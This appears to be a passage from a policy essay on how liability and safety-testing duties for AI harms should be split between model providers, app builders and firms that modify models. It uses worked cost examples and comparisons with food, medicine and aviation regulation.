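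Making only the provider liable would guarantee compensation as long as the provider could pay. But it would remove builders' incentive to be careful, which is small for those with little money and much larger for wealthy ones such as Epic. Joint liability is better in this respect because the provider can recover money from a builder that has some.

### Would provider liability shut out small builders?

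The main objection to making providers liable is that providers would raise prices or refuse to serve small firms. The increase would depend on the risk. Suppose App A, the tutor with 10,000 subscribers, is the builder in the table. If the provider passed on the full $48,000, App A's annual model bill of $480,000 would rise by 10%, or 40 cents per subscriber per month. Because the app store takes 15%, App A would have to raise its $10 price by 47 cents to keep its margin.

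That increase is noticeable but not ruinous. It also isn't a new cost to society, since injured users would otherwise bear it. If the provider charged according to risk, builders of dangerous apps would pay more than careful builders, which would give them a reason to improve even though they couldn't afford the damages themselves. Under a flat charge, the maker of a harmless spreadsheet assistant would subsidise careless toy makers.

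Fixed costs are a bigger problem for small firms. Suppose the provider also spends $6,000 a year checking each builder and passes that on. App A would pay 5 cents per subscriber per month, but a tutoring app with 1,000 subscribers would pay 50 cents, and one with 100 would pay $5. The provider might find it simpler to refuse small builders. It could avoid much of this expense by using automated tests and reserving full reviews for products that are risky or have many users.

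Some providers would probably still exclude whole categories of apps, as Google's Gemini API terms already do for children's apps. That could keep out careful builders along with careless ones. Builders might also switch to open-weight models whose makers are outside the law's reach or have no money to pay damages, which would leave victims worse off. These are good reasons to limit provider liability to defective models and to a provider's own part in an app's design, as the EU directive and the component-parts doctrine roughly do.

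### Do liability caps bind the victim?

A contract between a model provider and an app builder doesn't bind a student who never agreed to it. The EU directive bars any contract, including the tutor's own terms of use, from limiting what an injured person can claim under the directive. It also prevents member states from capping a firm's liability. In the United States, the effect of an app's terms depends on state law, and courts may refuse to enforce them, particularly against a child.

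A cap can still hurt a victim indirectly. In the earlier example, App A owed an injured student $3 million and could normally recover at most $480,000 of it from the provider. If App A has only $200,000 of its own, the student could collect at most $680,000, even though the provider could easily pay the rest. To collect more from the provider, the student would need a direct claim against it, and *Garcia* settled without resolving how far the component-parts doctrine allows such a claim.

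## Which principle should decide who carries a duty?

Lawmakers divide duties between model providers and app builders in very different ways, partly because they disagree about which principle should decide who carries a duty. Some people want to regulate only the uses of AI. Others would give a duty to the firm that can prevent the harm most cheaply, and others to the firm with the most control over it. A fourth view is that both firms should have duties that no contract can remove.

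### Regulate uses, not models

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) argues that governments should regulate how AI is used rather than how it is developed. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but it has no special regime for making hammers. Perault argues that governments similarly regulated websites and browsers but not the internet's underlying protocols. Because fraud is illegal with or without AI, Perault would rather train prosecutors than write rules for building models.

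Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups and has an interest in light regulation, but the view has wider support. *How should AI be regulated?* lists the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Arvind Narayanan among those who hold it. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who wants rules for high-risk areas such as health care and criminal justice. An article in Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which governed AI tools in hospitals without amendment. However, HIPAA mainly covers health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it generally doesn't apply to a health app that a consumer buys directly.

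The best argument for this approach is that many harms depend on context. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, note that the same ability lets a model write phishing emails and honest marketing copy. A rule for models therefore targets harm less precisely than a rule for a particular product.

A hammer is a poor comparison for an AI homework tutor, though, because a hammer does only what its owner uses it to do, while the tutor can recommend dangerous fasting to a student who meant no harm. Even a hammer's maker may have to pay damages if the head flies off.

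Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that only a model's developer can prevent some harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. This is mostly right for weapons, but less convincing for another of Ritchie's examples, models that start sexual conversations with children, because a company that builds a toy on the model can filter those conversations too.

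Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue against basing regulation on either uses or models. Rules for uses can be just as expensive as rules for models, they argue, because compliance costs discourage customers from adopting AI. Rules for models go out of date. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger models at coding but probably used too little computing power to fall under a bill California was then considering. They would instead regulate the few companies that spend the most on developing AI. That suits the catastrophic risks they are writing about, but it doesn't settle who should test an app such as a homework tutor.

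### Give the duty to the least-cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to charge the cost of a harm to the party that can prevent it most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider.

People often disagree about who that is. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the app builder could have added a warning, the platform that spread the information could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it.

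The answer can also depend on how many apps share a hazard. Suppose a provider could stop its model from giving teenagers dangerous diet advice for $600,000 a year. App B, the more careful of the two invented homework tutors, spends $36,000 a year on filters that would do the same. If App B is the only tutor on the model, its builder is the least-cost avoider. If 17 tutors need the same filters, they would spend $612,000 a year between them, and the provider is the least-cost avoider.

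In practice, neither measure would catch everything. Say each tutor causes $100,000 of expected harm a year and the provider's work halves it. If App B's filters stop 80% of what remains, they prevent another $40,000 of harm for $36,000, so they are still worth buying. But if only the provider is liable, App B has no financial reason to buy them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that doesn't have to pay for it will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

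Firms that negotiate can correct some mistakes in where the law puts liability. Tsoy finds that making the provider liable for accidents in the game changes little, because the provider can recover the cost through higher fees. A small builder that pays a posted price is less likely to negotiate an efficient split.

### Follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability

Teichmann proposes four tests for dividing duties.

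- **Control:** A provider controls the training data and the model's design. A hospital controls who uses the finished tool and whether a person checks its output.
- **Foreseeability:** A provider can expect its model to produce toxic text or disinformation. An employer can expect a hiring tool to discriminate.
- **Benefit:** Firms that profit from AI should help pay for its safety. A bank that saves money by automating credit scoring should spend some of the savings on monitoring.
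- **Capability:** A provider can retrain a model that reveals personal data. A hospital can test a diagnostic tool on its own patients.

A court can apply these tests without estimating what every possible precaution would have cost, but the tests can point to different firms. For each subscriber to App A, the tutor that does no safety work, the provider collects $4.00 a month and the builder keeps $1.00. Even though the provider has its own costs, the benefit test may well point to the provider. The control test points to the builder, which decides whether to offer the product to 14-year-olds.

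For doubtful cases, Teichmann suggests asking who controls the feature in question and can fix it. This test seems right for deciding who should act, but asking who benefits is more useful for deciding who should pay.

*Law at the Speed of AI* relies on control alone, and would make whoever controls a layer of an AI system liable for failures in that layer. This works well for Codeway's badly configured database, but less well for the workplace chatbot that turned passing stress into a formal report, because each of its components did roughly what its maker intended.

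Control also changes over time. Teichmann observes that the EU AI Act relaxes some duties for open-source models because the provider gives up control when it releases them. But the provider had full control before the release and chose to give it up. A law can reasonably require the provider to test the model before release, even if requiring monitoring afterwards would be unreasonable.

### Give both firms duties that neither can contract away

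EU food law gives each business duties for its own stage of the supply chain, regardless of its contracts. A similar AI law might require the provider to test its model and disclose known weaknesses, and the builder to test the finished app. Either firm could still pay the other to do the work, but it couldn't escape a penalty by showing that the other had agreed to take over the duty.

The main reason for such a rule is that providers have more bargaining power. They write the access terms, so if a contract could move a duty, most duties would probably end up with builders. Shavell's point about incentives also supports keeping both firms responsible. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest joint liability across the whole chain for harms that are wrong in any context, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

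This principle would leave duties where the law puts them, but it doesn't determine which firm should do each task. Without another principle to divide the work, both firms might pay for the same test while nobody runs another that is needed.

### Where the principles agree

The table applies each principle to the five kinds of hazard. The entries are inferences, because none of these authors sorts hazards in quite this way.

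| Hazard | Regulate uses | Least-cost avoider | Teichmann's four tests | Duties on both firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw inherited from the model | Builder or deployer | Provider, if many apps share the flaw | Mainly provider | Provider tests and discloses, builder checks the output |
| Hazard of the setting | Builder or deployer | Builder or deployer | Builder or deployer | Builder tests in the setting, provider states the model's limits |
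| Faulty integration | Builder | Builder | Builder | Builder tests the whole app, provider documents the model |
| Modified model | Firm that puts it to use | Modifier, or provider if it can cheaply block the change | Mainly modifier | Modifier repeats safety tests, provider warns of risky changes |
| Misuse of a dangerous capability | User | User, or provider if the law can't reach the user | Mainly provider | Provider adds safeguards, builder reports abuse |

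The principles largely agree on who should carry the duty for hazards of the setting and faulty integration. The builder chose the setting and connected the parts, so it should test the result. The deployer should check how the app works in its own organisation.

The principles conflict over flaws that an app inherits from its model. When Google's Gemma understated women's needs in care records, a builder could have detected the bias and chosen another model, but it couldn't have retrained Gemma. The conflict mostly disappears if the law assigns precautions instead of whole hazards. It can require the builder to check its app's output, and the provider to investigate and correct flaws that builders report.

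The conflict over misuse is harder to resolve. The strongest reason not to regulate uses alone is that punishing the user is not always enough. It may be enough for an ordinary fraud, where a court can order repayment, but no penalty can undo the deaths from a biological weapon. Curl and Rozenshtein add that the law often can't reach anonymous or foreign offenders.

### Firms that modify models

Every principle is hard to apply to a modified model because both the provider and the modifier have shaped it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines firms that fine-tune a model or change it in other ways, such as adding software that lets it use tools. It excludes firms that use a model unchanged, so its proposals don't cover the simplest thin apps.

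A modification can raise risk by making a model more capable, as well as by weakening its safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques for improving finished models, most of which raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. There is much less evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues found few verified cases, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused an injury.

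Regulating these firms directly is difficult because there are so many. During 2023, the number of organisations using a Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000. They range from individuals to multinationals, and many can't see enough of the original model to judge what their changes have done. Some would ignore the rules because they couldn't afford to comply or didn't expect anyone to check.

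Putting every duty on the provider has drawbacks too. A provider that is responsible for other firms' changes may ban modifications or store customers' conversations for long periods. Providers also can't monitor copies of an open-weight model. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend three steps.

1. Governments should issue voluntary guidance for both groups. For example, modifiers should report incidents, and providers should say which changes are risky.
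2. Rules for providers should require them to consider how others might modify their models, and to add safeguards where feasible.
3. Governments should monitor the harm that modified models cause, and regulate some modifiers directly if the other measures aren't enough.

Their sketch of direct regulation would apply only if the original model was already regulated. The modifier must also have knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or have another reason to think the risk might be unacceptable. The modifier would then have to register and show either that its changes hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the danger.

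This scheme targets dangerous changes better than the EU's computing-power threshold does. But it could miss accidents, such as when a tutoring company unknowingly weakens a model's refusals. Williams and colleagues would count an explicit warning from the provider as a reason to suspect danger, so the scheme would work much better if providers had to give such warnings. A duty to repeat a standard safety test after any fine-tuning would also catch some of these accidents, at a modest cost.

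### Where the food comparison fails

A laboratory can test peanut butter for *Salmonella*, and proper roasting kills the bacteria no matter who eats the product. No equivalent step removes bad diet advice from a model, because the same advice about fasting may be harmless to a healthy adult and dangerous to a 14-year-old. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a test before release would have to anticipate every task, tool and context, including tools that don't exist yet.

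The difference is one of degree, since peanuts that are safe for most people can kill someone with an allergy. Still, a law shouldn't treat a passed test as proof that a model is safe in every app. It could instead copy food rules for hazards that depend on use. Williams and colleagues point out that American makers of food additives must give customers "adequate directions for use", so that the finished food stays within safe limits. A provider might state that it had tested a model only with adults, in conversations of up to 50 messages. A builder that wanted to use the model outside those conditions would have to do its own tests.

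Models also change after delivery in a way that food doesn't. Brown notes that the speed of change makes it hard even to specify a model's features precisely. If a provider releases a new version every two months, an annual audit like those in American food law would examine one version in six. Tests should therefore follow significant changes rather than a fixed schedule.

Medicine and aviation offer better examples. According to Williams and colleagues, a drug company in the EU or UK can make minor changes to a medicine by notifying the regulator, but it needs approval before making major ones. A firm that modifies a certified aircraft must show that the new part works safely with the rest of the plane. For riskier apps, the law could require a provider to announce major updates and keep the old version available while builders test the new one. But since a provider can correct a fault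 in thousands of apps at once, the law can also require a faster repair than it could from a food company.

Some technology companies also have enough bargaining power to impose standards on their suppliers, as supermarkets do. Brown cites Apple's statement that it had directed the removal of more than 150 smelters and refineries from its supply chain since 2009. Few app builders have such power over a model provider, so a rule requiring every builder to audit its provider would work only for large customers such as Epic.

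Builders need either a legal right to information or a shared audit of each model. Teichmann recommends standard contract clauses that would require providers to report newly discovered risks and help fix them. Because there are only a few large providers, a regulator can also supervise them more easily, as Curl and Rozenshtein note of concentrated industries in general.

When the supplier is the stronger party, the law can require it to check its customers. Williams and colleagues describe EU rules on chemicals that can be used to make explosives. Sellers must verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and must report suspicious transactions. The law could likewise require a model provider to ask customers whether they are making a children's toy, as Anthropic already asks its customers.

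### Do shared duties leave nobody responsible?

If the law gives the model provider and the app builder the same vague duty, such as to take reasonable care, the provider can blame the app's design and the builder can blame the model.

Giving each firm separate tasks reduces this problem. A regulator can check whether the builder ran test conversations and whether the provider disclosed a known weakness without deciding which firm caused an injury. In Teichmann's view, matching duties to what each firm can do stops firms from evading responsibility by blaming one another.

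Compensation is harder to divide because it depends on who caused the harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chain in which different companies supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it. A victim may find it nearly impossible to prove each company's share of the harm. The paper proposes borrowing from the American Superfund law on cleaning up polluted sites and making each company prove that its share was smaller than alleged. It also proposes moving liability from the developer towards a firm that removes the model's safeguards.

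Without joint liability, even a correct division can leave the victim short. If each firm owed only its own share of a $3 million award, a provider that was 30% at fault would pay $900,000. A builder with only $200,000 would pay that, and the student would be $1.9 million short.

Some legal systems impose joint liability only on a firm whose share of the fault reaches a threshold. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, includes a scenario with a threshold of 51%. Under such a rule, if damages were $3 million, a provider 50% at fault would owe $1.5 million, and one 51% at fault could owe the full amount. Nobody can measure fault in an AI supply chain that precisely. It would be simpler to make every firm at fault jointly liable and let them settle their shares afterwards. The study cites earlier research that found no support for a simple version of the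 theory that juries blame whichever firm is richest, which providers may fear would happen under joint liability.

### Do duties on thin apps entrench large firms?

Perault argues that start-ups can't assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, as a large company can. Williams and colleagues likewise warn that rules for firms that modify models could drive small ones out of the market.

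This is a serious objection to expensive paperwork, but it doesn't favour regulating only how models are used. That would put the duties on the companies that build apps, and many firms that make thin apps are small. Rules for models can spare small developers, as the American frontier laws largely do.

Duties on providers can also strengthen large firms if providers respond by turning away small customers. Tsoy finds that strict safety standards reduce profits and might cause a provider to leave the market, which would give builders less choice.

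Sharing the fixed costs would help. App B spends $48,000 a year on testing. Suppose $36,000 of that pays for writing and updating the test conversations, and $12,000 for running them. If 100 tutoring companies shared one set of conversations, each would pay $360 for it, and App B's total would fall to $12,360. Each company would still have to test its own app.

Teichmann also supports simpler compliance for small firms. A small company that fine-tunes a model might document its limits and test it for one narrow use, leaving the model's general flaws to the original provider. But a firm's size shouldn't excuse it from dealing with a serious hazard. Williams and colleagues note that size is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk, and a toy company with three employees can sell to thousands of children.

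Even if a builder's duties depended on the hazard and the number of users, some makers of children's toys and companion apps couldn't afford the necessary tests. Keeping their products off the market would reduce competition, but selling them untested would leave children to bear the risk.
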